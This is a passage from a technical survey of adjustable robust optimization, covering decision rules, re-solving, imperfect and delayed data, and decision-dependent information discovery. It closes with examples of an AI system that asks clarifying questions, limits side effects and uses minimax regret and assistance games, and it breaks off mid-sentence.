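To find out how much the remaining rules worsen the solution, Daryalal and colleagues also compute a lower bound. As in the dual bound for affine rules, they assign a probability distribution to $Z$ and let the penalties for violating some constraints follow decision rules. Thomä and colleagues describe these relaxed constraints as the non-anticipativity constraints and those that connect the stages. The result is a two-stage stochastic program. Since the bound depends on the distribution, Daryalal and colleagues also search for a distribution that makes it as high as possible. In tests on ordering, facility location and investment problems, they report considerably smaller gaps between the two bounds than with existing methods.

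| Method | What it needs | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | A few numbers that sum up the past | Data linked across periods, or many quantities that carry over |
| Affine rules | Fixed recourse | Yes-or-no decisions, and responses with sharp kinks |
| Splitting the uncertainty set | A good choice of splits | Many periods |
| Two-stage decision rules | A method for the two-stage problem that remains | Problems whose worst scenario is hard to find |
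| Lagrangian dual decision rules | A probability distribution on $Z$ | A badly chosen distribution; they yield a bound and no plan |

Robust dual dynamic programming improves its estimates of $J_t$ step by step instead of filling a table. According to Daryalal and colleagues, it applies to continuous decisions and to data that vary independently from period to period.

### Solving again every period

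A planner rarely follows a 24-period rule unchanged. With a *folding horizon*, the planner solves the model again each period with the data then known and carries out only the current decision. The original guarantee still holds if the planner slices $Z$, keeping only the scenarios that match the data observed so far. The old affine rule, with the known data filled in, is still an affine rule for the remaining periods, so the new solution cannot have a higher worst-case cost. Since the planner carries out only the current decision, one can ask whether the rest of the rule matters.

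The rule matters a great deal if the planner does carry it out, because minimizing the worst-case cost leaves much of the rule undetermined. The rule $\zeta/2$ from the shortage example matches the ideal order only in the worst case. Delage and Iancu explain that when the data turn out milder than the worst case, the planner can respond badly and still stay within the guaranteed cost. This is not true for a planner who minimizes expected cost, since a poor response to any event with positive probability raises the expected cost.

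De Ruiter and colleagues measured the effect on the production problem. For each level of uncertainty, they compared three affine rules with the same worst-case cost: the cheapest at expected demand, the most expensive there, and the one their solver happened to return. An affine rule's cost is linear in demand, so its cost at expected demand is also its mean cost. The table shows mean costs. The last two columns are averages over 100 simulated demand paths, in which the planner solves the problem again each period and always chooses either the best or the worst of the optimal rules.

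| Demand may deviate by | Best rule | Solver's rule | Worst rule | Best, solving again | Worst, solving again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 33,932 | 35,105 | 35,105 | 33,909 | 33,912 |
| 5% | 34,073 | 35,953 | 36,389 | 34,057 | 34,059 |
| 10% | 34,416 | 38,136 | 38,990 | 34,327 | 34,351 |
| 20% | 35,077 | 40,174 | 42,766 | 34,495 | 34,532 |

At a deviation of 20%, the worst rule costs 21.9% more than the best on average, and 59.4% more on one demand path. The solver's rule costs 14.5% more on average, and other solver settings did not produce a much better rule. At deviations up to 10%, the worst rule incurs the worst-case cost whatever the demand.

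This can distort comparisons with static plans. At 2.5%, the solver's affine rule is only 0.5% cheaper on average than the static plan, while the best affine rule is 3.8% cheaper and has the same guarantee as the solver's.

With a folding horizon, the choice of rule hardly matters here, changing the mean cost by at most 0.1% and the cost on any single path by at most 0.7%. To find out why, de Ruiter and colleagues held the worst-case cost at its optimum and found the smallest and largest current output compatible with it. The two were equal in almost every period, so all the optimal rules agreed on the current decision. The only exceptions were in periods 6 and 18, depending on the factory. Solving again also improved little on the best rule, lowering the mean cost by 1.7% at a deviation of 20%. At lower deviations, the difference is within the sampling error of 100 paths.

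### Choosing among equally safe plans

Solving again cannot repair a first decision that was poor from the start. Another example from de Ruiter and colleagues, slightly rewritten, has a planner who earns $ax+r$. The planner fixes $x$ between 0 and 1 now and later collects a rebate $r$ of at most $b+b^2$. The numbers $a$ and $b$ vary independently between 0 and 1, and the planner learns $b$ before choosing $r$, but learns $a$ only at the end. In the worst case both are 0, so no plan can guarantee more than 0. All four of these plans guarantee exactly that:

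| Plan | $x$ | $r$ | Mean profit if $a$ and $b$ are uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1 | $0$ | 1/2 |
| Affine, badly chosen | 0 | $b/2$ | 1/4 |
| Affine, well chosen | 1 | $b$ | 1 |
| Quadratic | 1 | $b+b^2$ | 4/3 |

A solver that looks only at the worst case could return any of them, and the badly chosen affine plan earns less on average than the static one. With a folding horizon, the planner would always collect the full rebate, but would still lose $a$ after starting with $x=0$.

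De Ruiter and colleagues recommend a remedy in two steps:

1. Solve the problem as usual and note the optimal worst-case cost.
2. Minimize the cost for the expected data, with the added constraint that the worst-case cost may not exceed the value from step 1.

The second step is about as much work as the first. In the example, it selects $x=1$ because the expected value of $a$ is positive.

This procedure is related to Iancu and Trichakis's notion of a *Pareto robustly optimal* solution. A robust optimal solution has this property if no other robust feasible solution is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. The plan with $x=0$ and $r=b/2$ is not Pareto robustly optimal, since $x=1$ with the same rebate is better whenever $a$ is positive.

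For affine rules with fixed costs, the second step guarantees the property whenever the expected data lie in the interior of $Z$. Suppose another affine rule were never more expensive and sometimes cheaper. The saving would be an affine function of the data that is nonnegative on $Z$ and positive somewhere in it. Such a function cannot be zero at an interior point, because it would then be negative on one side of that point. The other rule would therefore be cheaper for the expected data too, and the second step would have returned that rule or an even cheaper one. A nonlinear rule may still do better, as the quadratic plan does.

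The planner can also minimize the expected cost directly and keep only the constraints robust. In the production problem at a deviation of 20%, this lowers the mean cost by 11, to 35,066, and raises the worst-case cost by 25, to 44,298. These differences are so small that it hardly matters which of the two methods the planner uses.

### Does the first decision need a robust model?

A planner has to allow for later responses when choosing the first decision, even if they never carry out the later part of a rule. In the example with ten towns, a planner who treats late shipments as fixed will stock every town, and cannot recover the money spent on that stock by solving the problem again after the needs are known.

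A simpler approach is to plan for one forecast and revise the plan as data arrive. Heslenfeld compared the first orders from this approach with those from the affine model, for the production problem with a starting stock of 1,250 units. Heslenfeld used 4,000 random demand paths and computed the best production plan for each as if the path were known in advance.

At a deviation of 20%, both approaches run the first two factories at their full capacity of 567 units in the first period. The third factory makes 416 units in the affine plan but runs at full capacity in nearly half of the single-path plans. At a deviation of 5%, it makes 566 units in the affine plan and 567 in most single-path plans. Heslenfeld considers larger first orders better because they go together with lower total costs as the uncertainty shrinks. The thesis concludes that the affine model gives worse first decisions when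 uncertainty is high and similar ones when it is low, so the extra effort it takes may be unnecessary.

The storage limit leads to a different conclusion. First-period demand is at least 800 units when the deviation is 20%. If the factories make $567+567+416=1{,}550$ units, the warehouse ends the period with at most

$$1{,}250+1{,}550-800 = 2{,}000$$

units, which is exactly its capacity. At a deviation of 5% the lowest demand is 950, and the same calculation allows 1,700 units, again exactly the affine order. The affine plan thus produces as much as it safely can. With all three factories at full capacity, the warehouse overflows whenever demand is below 951 units. If demand is uniform between 800 and 1,200, this happens 38% of the time.

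A single-path plan keeps stock within the storage limit only for the demand it assumes. The thesis compares the orders only by size and does not simulate what happens when actual demand differs, so the larger orders don't show that the simpler method is better. With hard limits on stock, they can make the plan fail in the first period. The lower total costs at low uncertainty have a separate cause, since a smaller uncertainty set always lowers the guaranteed cost.

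### When the planner no longer believes the old limits

A planner is *time consistent* if, when an event occurs, they still prefer the action they had planned for it. A planner who uses dynamic programming and slices the uncertainty set is time consistent, but one who rebuilds the set from scratch each period may not be, as the coffee stand example shows.

Suppose demand in the first half of the morning was two units. The owner has one unit left, and the slice limits the remaining demand to one unit, so the original plan is to buy nothing more. Delage and Iancu describe two situations in which the owner might face this decision. In the first, the stand stays in the lobby of a hotel with 300 guests, few of whom buy more than one cup. After 200 cups, it is reasonable to expect at most 100 more, so the owner keeps to the plan.

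In the second, the stand moves to another hotel for the second half of the morning. The owner originally assumed a limit on total demand only because high demand at both hotels seemed unlikely. But high demand at the first hotel is no reason to expect low demand at the second. The owner now believes that demand there can again reach two units, and buys one more unit at a cost of 4 to avoid a possible shortage that would cost 10. The total cost is 7, although the original plan guaranteed a cost of at most 3.

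An owner who had foreseen this change of mind would have bought more at the start. If the second demand can reach 2 whatever the first was, total demand can reach 4, and the worst-case cost is

$$x+4\max(4-x,\,0).$$

The best choice is four units at the start, for a total of 4. Delage and Iancu formulate this as a *bilevel problem*, in which the later decision must be optimal for the set the planner will use at that time. For the coffee stand, this gives the same result as using a box from the beginning.

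Planners who use a budgeted set and restore the full budget each period run the same risk. In the production problem the set is a box, so the slice for future demand never changes and solving again could not cause this kind of inconsistency. A planner who slices the set may also depart from an earlier rule, for instance by ordering one unit instead of $\zeta/2$ when the shortage is one unit. This departure is harmless because the new decision keeps the old guarantee and often costs less.

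The same problem can arise when a planner guards against a family of probability distributions. According to *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Optimization with Nested Distance* (2022), a model that takes the worst distribution once over the whole horizon is hard to break down into periods and may be time inconsistent. In the purely worst-case problem, by contrast, taking the maximum over all of $Z$ always gives the same result as taking successive maxima over its slices.

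### Raising dikes before the sea has risen

In flood protection, planners wait decades for the data. Postek, den Hertog and colleagues (2016), in *Adjustable robust strategies for flood protection*, planned investments for the Rhine Estuary–Drechtsteden area in the Netherlands, where the lower Rhine and Meuse approach the sea. The planner decides when and by how much to heighten each dike segment, and whether and when to take large-scale measures, such as sending more of a river's water through another branch. These are all yes-or-no decisions, made to minimize total discounted cost.

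Each segment $s$ must meet a height requirement at every time $t$, which rises with the sea:

$$n_{s}(t) = n_{s}(0) + \beta_s\cdot(\text{sea level rise up to time } t).$$

The factor $\beta_s$ is larger for segments close to the sea. The study divides the planning horizon into long periods. In each period, the rise can differ from its forecast by up to a fraction $\rho$, independently of the other periods. The planner learns the actual rise at the end of the period.

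The planner can then change course depending on whether the rise was above or below the forecast. With four periods this gives a tree with eight paths, each with its own investment schedule, and any two schedules must be identical until their paths separate. Suppose the forecast is 30 cm for each of two periods and $\rho$ is 40%, so the actual rise is between 18 and 42 cm per period. The initial investments must allow for 42 cm in the first period. If the first rise is below the forecast, the planner has to prepare for a total rise of up to 72 cm, and otherwise for up to 84 cm.

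Minimizing the worst-case cost would not reward this flexibility. The fastest rise in every period is the worst scenario for all segments at once, so the static and adjustable worst-case costs are equal, as under constraint-wise uncertainty. A solver could also return needlessly expensive schedules for the milder paths, as long as none costs more than the worst one. Postek and colleagues therefore minimize an average of the costs over the paths, while still requiring every schedule to meet the safety requirements for every rise on its path. Unlike the two-step remedy, this allows the most expensive path to cost more if savings on the other paths outweigh the increase. They split each interval at the forecast for simplicity, because the method of separating critical scenarios cannot help when there is only one critical scenario.

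Allowing for 40% uncertainty in the sea level rise increased the total cost by less than 10% and changed which investments are optimal now. The study also tested optimistic plans that the planner could repair if the sea rose faster than expected, which is close to planning for a single forecast and revising the plan later. In the bad scenarios, these plans cost more in the long run, even with repairs, than plans that allowed for uncertainty from the start.

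## What is revealed, when, and how accurately

At the end of each period, the flood planners learn exactly how far the sea has risen, at no cost. All the models so far similarly assume that data arrive free, on time and without error. In practice, sales reports contain mistakes or come in late, and some facts can be learned only by paying for them. De Ruiter and colleagues cite a study that found errors in 65% of inventory records.

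### Readings that may be wrong

In the toy program with a surcharge $a$ between 0 and $L$, a planner who knows $a$ exactly takes the full rebate, $y=-ax$, and reaches the optimum of 1. Suppose the planner instead sees only a reading $\hat a$, which can be off by up to $\rho$ in either direction, and treats it as exact by setting $y=-\hat a x$. Whenever the reading is too high, the rebate is too large and violates the constraint $-ax\le y$ for every positive order $x$, however small $\rho$ is.

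The planner can safely count on a surcharge of at least $\hat a-\rho$, or 0 if that number is negative. The best rule is therefore $y=-\max(\hat a-\rho,0)\,x$. The budget constraint must hold for the highest surcharge that fits the reading, so it becomes

$$\big(1+\min(\hat a+\rho,\,L)-\max(\hat a-\rho,\,0)\big)\,x\le 1.$$

The difference between the minimum and the maximum is the length of the interval of surcharges that fit the reading. The longest such interval has length $2\rho$ or $L$, whichever is smaller, so the optimum is

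$$x=\max\Big\{\frac{1}{1+2\rho},\ \frac{1}{1+L}\Big\}.$$

For $L=4$ this gives:

| Largest error $\rho$ | Optimal order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 or more | 0.2 |

A planner who ignores the reading can always order 0.2, the static optimum. With $\rho=0.5$, allowing for the error multiplies the order by 2.5. With $\rho=2$, the reading no longer improves the guarantee, because a reading of 2 is consistent with every surcharge from 0 to 4.

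The same idea works for affine rules in general. The planner treats the true data $\zeta$ and the reading $\hat\zeta$ together as the uncertain data, limits the error $\zeta-\hat\zeta$ to some convex set, and uses the rule $y=q+Q\hat\zeta$. With fixed recourse, every constraint then has the form $s^\top\zeta+p^\top\hat\zeta\le r$. For any vector $v$, one can split the left-hand side into three parts:

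$$s^\top\zeta+p^\top\hat\zeta=(s-v)^\top\zeta+(p+v)^\top\hat\zeta+v^\top(\zeta-\hat\zeta).$$

The worst case of each part over its own set is easy to compute, and the three worst cases add up to an upper limit on the whole. De Ruiter and colleagues prove by duality that the best choice of $v$ makes this limit exact. Each constraint therefore needs only a few more variables than before. In the toy program, take $Q=-x$. Choosing $v=x$ in the budget constraint and $v=-x$ in the rebate constraint leaves only the error terms:

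$$x+q+\rho x\le 1,\qquad \rho x\le q.$$

With $q=\rho x$ the order is $1/(1+2\rho)$, so an affine rule is optimal here as long as $\rho$ is at most $L/2$.

De Ruiter and colleagues applied the method to the production problem with three factories, at a demand deviation of 20%. They compared it with affine rules that use only exact data, and with rules that treat every estimate as exact. For the last comparison they simulated 100 demand paths and counted those on which the stock broke a limit. The errors in the table are percentages of expected demand. (The paper also describes them as shares of the 20% deviation, but that does not fit its results, in which an estimate with a 20% error is worth no more than no estimate.)

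| What the factories know when they set output in period $t$ | Cost when allowing for errors | Cost with exact data only | Paths below minimum / above maximum stock if they trust the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period $t$ within 5%, earlier demand exactly | 44,239 | 44,273 | 70 / 44 |
| Period $t-1$ within 5%, earlier demand exactly | 44,438 | 44,582 | 12 / 11 |
| Period $t-2$ within 5%, earlier demand exactly | 44,955 | no feasible plan | 0 / 2 |
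| Last eight periods within 5%, earlier demand exactly | 44,764 | no feasible plan | 18 / 15 |
| Last eight periods within 10%, earlier demand exactly | 45,429 | no feasible plan | 26 / 20 |

In the first row, the estimate lowers the guaranteed cost by less than 0.1%, but trusting it takes the stock below the minimum on 70 of the 100 paths. Even with an error of only 1%, this happens on 69 paths, probably because a planner who believes demand is known exactly can keep the stock right at its limits, where even a small error can violate one.

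Better information can also raise the average cost. Compared with no estimate, an estimate of current demand accurate to within 1% lowers the worst-case cost by 66 but raises the mean cost from 34,905 to 35,166. De Ruiter and colleagues used the two-step procedure, which minimizes the worst-case cost first, so it uses any extra information to lower that cost even if the average rises.

### Data that arrive late

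A quantity can take its value long before anyone observes it. *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020) distinguishes these two moments and notes that many models assume they coincide. Only the moment of observation matters to the planner, who has to treat a decision as here-and-now if its data arrive after its deadline.

In the production problem, the guaranteed cost is 44,199 if the factories know the current period's demand when they set their output. It rises to 44,273 if they know demand only up to the previous period, and to 44,582 if they know it only up to two periods before the current one. With one more period of delay, no affine rule gives a feasible plan.

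No other rule would give one either. If output in period $t$ can depend only on demand up to period $t-3$, the stock at the end of period $t$ has to absorb all the uncertainty in demand over the last three periods. Around the winter peak, expected demand over three successive periods totals 4,466 units, and a deviation of 20% either way gives a range of 1,786. The warehouse can absorb a range of only 1,500. With two unknown periods the range is 1,193, which fits.

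A prompt estimate can be more useful than an exact figure that comes late. If the factories know demand in the most recent eight periods within 1% and older demand exactly, they can guarantee a cost of at most 44,364, compared with 44,582 if they have exact figures only up to period $t-2$.

The ten towns show how delay uses up the gain from waiting. One unit of need can arise anywhere, early stock costs 1 per unit and late units cost 3. Suppose that $k$ towns report their needs only after the trucks have left. The planner can stock all but one of these $k$ towns and leave the other towns without stock. One late unit is then always enough. It covers the needs that the punctual towns report, and the rest of it goes to the late-reporting town without stock, which cannot need more than what remains of the single unit. For $k\ge 1$ the cost is

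$$\min(k+2,\ 10),$$

because stocking all ten towns is always possible. One late report costs nothing, as in the earlier example with two towns. With five late reports the cost is 7, and with eight or more it is 10, the static cost.

### Paying to find out

The planner's own actions may also determine what is revealed and when, which is called *information discovery*. An oil company learns the exact volume of an offshore reservoir only by building an expensive platform and starting to drill, and a drug company learns whether a drug works only by running a trial. *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu, 2020) models such problems by adding a yes-or-no decision $w_i$ for each uncertain number $\zeta_i$, with $w_i = 1$ if the planner chooses to observe it.

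Suppose the true data are $\bar\zeta$. After the observations, the planner can rule out everything except

$$Z(w,\bar\zeta)=\{\,\zeta\in Z:\ \zeta_i=\bar\zeta_i \text{ whenever } w_i=1\,\}.$$

If $C(x,w,y,\zeta)$ is the total cost, including the cost of observing, and infinite when a constraint fails, the problem is

$$\min_{x,\,w}\ \max_{\bar\zeta\in Z}\ \min_{y}\ \max_{\zeta\in Z(w,\bar\zeta)}\ C(x,w,y,\zeta).$$

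The planner first chooses $x$ and which components of the data to observe, and then sees their values. Next the planner chooses $y$, and finally faces the worst data that agree with $\bar\zeta$ on the observed components. If the planner observes everything, the last maximum disappears and the ordinary adjustable problem remains, while observing nothing makes the problem static.

Equivalently, the decision rule must satisfy $y(\zeta)=y(\zeta')$ whenever $\zeta$ and $\zeta'$ agree in all observed components. This is again non-anticipativity, but the requirement now depends on the decision $w$. For affine rules, it makes some coefficients zero, and the planner chooses which ones through $w$.

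For example, suppose that none of the ten towns reports on its own, but the planner can telephone any of them before the trucks leave, at a cost of $c$ per call. A town without a call is like a town that reports too late, so $j$ calls, for $j$ up to 9, lead to a worst-case cost of

$$\min(12-j,\ 10)+cj.$$

The first two calls don't lower the cost of supplies, each of the next seven lowers it by 1, and a tenth would not lower it further. The planner should therefore make nine calls if the cost per call, $c$, is less than 7/9, and none otherwise. A planner who considers only one more call at a time never makes the first, because that call saves nothing by itself.

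Vayanos and colleagues prepare several plans in advance and choose among them after the observations. In one test, an agent can open some of 50 boxes, within a budget, and must keep one of the boxes it opens. Preparing up to ten choices raised the guaranteed value by 126% on average over a single fixed choice, and took 14 seconds. An earlier method that divides the uncertainty set at preset breakpoints raised it by 109% and took about 7,000 seconds.

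### Questions about what people want

The uncertain data can also be a person's preferences, and the observations can be their answers to questions. Suppose three policies score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 6 and 6 on efficiency and fairness. The person values a policy at $w$ times its efficiency plus $1-w$ times its fairness, where $w$ is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. The *regret* of recommending a policy is the value of the best policy for the true $w$ minus the value of the recommended one. A planner who can't ask any questions should recommend the balanced policy, because its value is always 6 and its regret is at most 4, while either extreme policy could have a regret of 10.

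If the planner can ask the person one question, asking whether they prefer the efficient policy to the balanced one lowers the largest possible regret from 4 to 2. If they prefer the efficient policy, it is the best of the three. If they prefer the balanced one, $w$ is at most 0.6, and the planner should recommend the fair policy, which is then worth at least 4 and falls short of the best by at most 2. Asking the person to choose between the two extreme policies is better. If they choose the efficient one, $w$ is at least 0.5, so that policy is worth at least 5 and falls short of the best by at most 1.

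Vayanos and colleagues applied this approach to the allocation of donated kidneys in the United States, where a committee compares the simulated outcomes of many policies for ranking patients before choosing one. They simulated 20 candidate policies with the official simulator, using data from 2010. Each policy scores patients by time on dialysis, the life years they would gain from a transplant, antibody levels and age. They recorded 22 outcomes for each policy, such as the number of transplants by age group and deaths by race.

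The model represents a policy maker's rating of policy $i$ by a number $\zeta_i$ between 0 and 1. It is a rescaled weighted sum of the 22 outcomes with unknown weights, plus a deviation. All 20 deviations together may add up to at most $\Gamma$ in absolute value. A question asks the policy maker to rate one policy on the scale from 0 to 1. The system chooses a limited number of questions, sees the ratings and recommends the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

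$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\bar\zeta\in Z}\ \min_{i}\ \max_{\zeta\in Z(w,\bar\zeta)}\ \Big(\max_j \zeta_j-\zeta_i\Big).$$

Here $w$ marks the chosen questions. An answer also gives information about policies the system did not ask about, because the same weights determine all the ratings. This link weakens as $\Gamma$ grows. The results below are for eight questions, on a scale where 1 is the regret without any questions and 0 is the regret after all 20.

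| Total deviation $\Gamma$ | Regret if the recommendation ignores the answers | Regret after eight well-chosen questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.90 |

If the ratings follow the weighted sum exactly, asking eight of 20 possible questions removes 60% of the worst-case regret. At the largest deviation from that sum, it removes about a third. The breakpoint method did hardly better than a recommendation that ignores the answers. Vayanos and colleagues also report that the computed questions beat random ones in more than 90% of comparisons with more than five prepared recommendations. The caption of the figure showing this result names a different data set, so it is unclear whether the result concerns kidneys.

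These are calculated worst cases, and no committee member answered any questions. The model also treats each answer as exact, because the deviations represent the gap between a policy's true rating and the weighted sum, not errors in reporting that rating. This approach still assumes that data are accurate, though it no longer assumes they are free.

People find it easier to compare two options than to put a number on one, so *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) uses pairwise comparisons. It treats two cases, one in which the system asks all its questions at once and one in which each question can depend on the previous answers. The first case can be reformulated exactly as an integer program, which the study solves by column-and-constraint generation. For the second, it gives only a conservative approximation. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*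 (2023) reports using the method on a crowdsourcing platform to ask people which policies they preferred for prioritizing COVID-19 patients.

Errors in the answers matter just as errors in the surcharge reading do. In the example with three policies, suppose that people may name the less valuable of two policies if the difference is at most $\delta$. Choosing the efficient policy over the fair one then implies only that $w\ge \tfrac12-\delta/20$. At this bound, the efficient policy falls short of the balanced one by $1+\delta/2$ and of the fair one by $\delta$, so the regret can be as high as the larger of the two. At $\delta=4$ it reaches 4, which the planner can guarantee without asking anything, so the question no longer helps.

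Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, use a margin of this kind with real people. They ask participants to compare the overall outcomes of hypothetical allocation systems, and each answer rules out the weights that contradict it by more than the margin. After about 40 questions per participant, they combine the estimated weights and compute a new policy for allocating hearts, instead of choosing one from a fixed list. Under these weights, the current US policy achieves 66% of what would have been possible with hindsight, and the new policy achieves 95%. Both percentages are calculated as if the estimated weights were correct, so they don't measure how well the weights describe people. On that question, the study found that language models given participants'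 answers and written explanations did not predict the participants' choices better than the weights did.

### Why it is hard to choose the questions

In *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, the planner has to choose among a very large number of possible sets of observations. Chen, German and colleagues (2026), in *Robust decision-dependent information discovery is harder than robust optimization*, examine how much difficulty this adds. In their model, item $i$ costs $c_i$ plus a surcharge between 0 and $d_i$. The surcharges, each divided by its $d_i$, add up to at most $\Gamma$. The planner observes $k$ of the surcharges and then chooses items.

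If the planner needs only one item, the problem is easy. Let $W$ be the set of observed items and ask how much budget an adversary needs to keep the planner's cost at $z$ or more. The observed surcharges are final once the planner has seen them, so the adversary has to raise every observed item to $z$ separately. Among the unobserved items, the adversary can wait to see which one the planner picks, and so needs only enough budget for the most demanding one. In total this is

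$$\sum_{i\in W}\frac{\max(z-c_i,0)}{d_i}+\max_{i\notin W}\frac{\max(z-c_i,0)}{d_i}.$$

The planner wants to maximize this number and can do so by observing the items with the largest terms. For example, suppose ten suppliers each charge 1 plus a surcharge of up to 1, and all surcharges together are at most 1. Without observations, the planner may have to pay 2. After $k$ observations, for $k$ up to 9, the worst price is $1+1/(k+1)$, so the first observation lowers it to 1.50 and the second to 1.33. Each observation lowers the price by less than the one before, unlike the telephone calls to the towns.

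The problem becomes NP-complete when two items must be chosen. Chen and colleagues prove this using the puzzle of whether an even number of integers can be split into two groups of equal size and equal sum. They build a problem with one item for each integer and some extra items. The adversary needs the largest budget exactly when the observed items correspond to one such group, so a method that always finds the best observations would also solve the puzzle.

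The problem is hard because of the number of possible sets of observations. There are about 17 trillion ways to observe 10 items out of 100. The rest of the problem is easy, since a hundred items form only 4,950 pairs and the worst case for a given set of observations is quick to compute. Without observations, the robust problem with this kind of uncertainty set is no harder than the same problem with known costs.

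Chen and colleagues also show that the problem is in NP when linear constraints describe the permitted observations and choices. Despite its four stages, it is therefore easier in theory than two-stage problems with whole-number decisions in both stages, which are complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. If all items have the same largest surcharge, a fast method finds the best observations however many items must be chosen. This assumption suits a planner who knows little about the individual items, or whose data come from identical sensors.

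## Acting for someone whose wishes are not yet clear

The system for comparing kidney policies asked its questions first, then made a single recommendation. An AI system doing a longer task often has to start before the person it works for can answer, and some early steps are hard to undo. The adjustable problem describes this situation if the unknown quantity is the person's wishes rather than a demand or a price.

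| Adjustable planning | Acting for a person |
|---|---|
| Uncertain data $\zeta$ | Reward parameter $\theta$, which fixes what the person wants |
| Uncertainty set $Z$ | Set $\Theta$ of plausible readings of the request |
| Here-and-now decisions $x$ | Actions taken before the person has answered |
| Arrival of the data | Clarification |
| Wait-and-see decisions $y$ | Choices that depend on the answer |

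Let $V(x,y;\theta)$ be the value of the outcome to a person with reward parameter $\theta$, and let it be minus infinity if that person would find some action unacceptable. Values are to be maximized, so the operators change places:

$$\max_{x}\ \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \max_{y}\ V(x,y;\theta).$$

The early actions $x$ have to be acceptable under every candidate $\theta$ and leave a good choice of $y$ for each $\theta$.

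### Cutting a report

Suppose someone asks an AI system to shorten a long report for a meeting without saying who will attend. Option A drops the chapters for managers and is worth 10 if the audience is technical and 0 otherwise. Option B drops the technical chapters and is worth 0 if the audience is technical and 10 otherwise. Option C shortens everything a little and is worth 6 either way. The system can also correct the text, mark up both versions and wait to hear who will attend, but the delay lowers the value of the result by 1.

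| Choice | Technical audience | Managers | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A now | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B now | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Prepare, ask, then choose | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Committing now guarantees 6, and waiting for a certain answer guarantees 9. Waiting is better as long as the delay lowers the value by less than 4. But if the system deletes the chapters for managers while preparing and keeps no copy, only A remains possible. If the audience then turns out to be managers, A is worth 0 to them, or $-1$ after the delay. The guarantee is therefore lower than if the system had chosen any of the three options immediately.

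The comparison looks similar with probabilities. If the audience is technical with probability $q$, committing is worth $10q$, $10(1-q)$ or 6 on average, depending on the option. Waiting is worth 9, so committing is better only when $q$ is above 0.9 or below 0.1.

### When the guarantee is uninformative

The guarantee of 9 relies on there being only two readings. Suppose the audience may be mixed, and the person gives weight $w$ to the technical readers and $1-w$ to the managers, with $w$ anywhere from 0 to 1. A is then worth $10w$ and B $10(1-w)$. If $w$ is one half, C is the best choice even for a system that knows $w$, so waiting gives only $6-1=5$. A system that considers only the worst case would now choose C immediately, although waiting is still worth 9 for a purely technical audience.

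This happens whenever $\Theta$ is convex, closed and bounded, values are linear in $\theta$, and the system may pick among its options at random. The minimax theorem, used earlier for prepared plans, then shows that some fixed mixture of options guarantees as much as a system that knows $\theta$ in advance. Waiting cannot raise the guarantee, so a worst-case planner would never give up any value to get an answer.

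A worst-case comparison also assumes that values under different readings are on the same scale, which a person's preferences do not supply. Subtracting 20 from every value under the managers' reading changes neither the ranking of the options nor the differences in value between them. But the guarantees become $-20$ for A, $-10$ for B, $-14$ for C and $-11$ for waiting, so the worst-case planner now chooses B without asking. The managers' reading now gives the lower value for every option, so the technical reading no longer affects the choice.

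Regret, the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight, avoids both problems. Waiting always has a regret of 1, C has a regret of up to 4, and A and B have a regret of up to 10. These numbers stay the same with a mixed audience or after subtracting 20. In general, the two-stage regret problem is

$$\min_x\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \Big\{ \max_{x',y'} V(x',y';\theta) - \max_y V(x,y;\theta) \Big\}.$$

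The first term in the braces is the value of the best plan in hindsight. One can let the adversary choose this plan along with $\theta$, which gives

$$\min_x\ \max_{\theta,\,x',\,y'}\ \min_y\ \big\{ V(x',y';\theta) - V(x,y;\theta) \big\}.$$

This is an adjustable robust problem whose uncertain data are $\theta$ and the hindsight plan together. Poursoltani and Delage use this connection in *Adjustable Robust Optimization Reformulations of Two-Stage Worst-Case Regret Minimization Problems* for linear problems with uncertainty in the objective or the right-hand sides. Planners can then also use column-and-constraint generation or affine rules to minimize regret.

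Comparing regrets across readings still requires a common unit. If the managers' values, including the loss from delay, are multiplied by 20, waiting has a regret of 20 and B has a regret of 10, so the system should choose B without asking. One remedy is to rescale each reading so that its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0. Waiting then has a regret of 0.1 again, but only because the rescaling assumes that every reading has the same amount at stake.

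*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives some evidence that the choice of criterion matters in practice. It studies systems that ask about an unknown reward and act over many steps. Worst-case policies were much faster to compute, since they need only a pair of linear programs, but policies that minimize the largest possible regret had much lower regret under the true reward. The comparison somewhat favours the regret-minimizing policies because it measures both kinds by regret.

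### Questions about side effects

Often the person has stated the main goal clearly but not what the system may change while pursuing it. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) assume that the system may not change anything without the person's explicit permission. The system can ask about a limited number of possible changes, and it chooses the questions that minimize its maximum regret. Its plan must be safe for every candidate $\theta$, so regret measures only the efficiency lost by not knowing more.

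Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel. Its safe route takes 10 minutes. A route over a carpet would take 4 minutes, and a route that requires opening a door and moving a box behind it would take 1 minute, but the robot doesn't know whether it may walk on the carpet, open the door or move the box. If it doesn't ask, it takes the safe route and may take 9 minutes longer than a robot that knows what is allowed.

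Asking one question leaves the largest loss at 9 minutes. Whichever of the three things the robot asks about, the answer may be no, or may leave the fastest route uncertain while the carpet is off limits. Asking about both the door and the box lowers the largest loss to 6 minutes, which occurs when one of them is off limits but the carpet is not. Asking about the carpet and the door leaves it at 9. As with the telephone calls to the towns, a robot that judges each question separately would never ask the first one.

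### Assistance games

The models so far separate the person's answer from the system's work. In an *assistance game*, both take place in the same environment. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. Fern and colleagues had described a similar model in 2014. The two players choose actions $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$ at each step $t$, the state $s_t$ of the environment changes, and together they maximize

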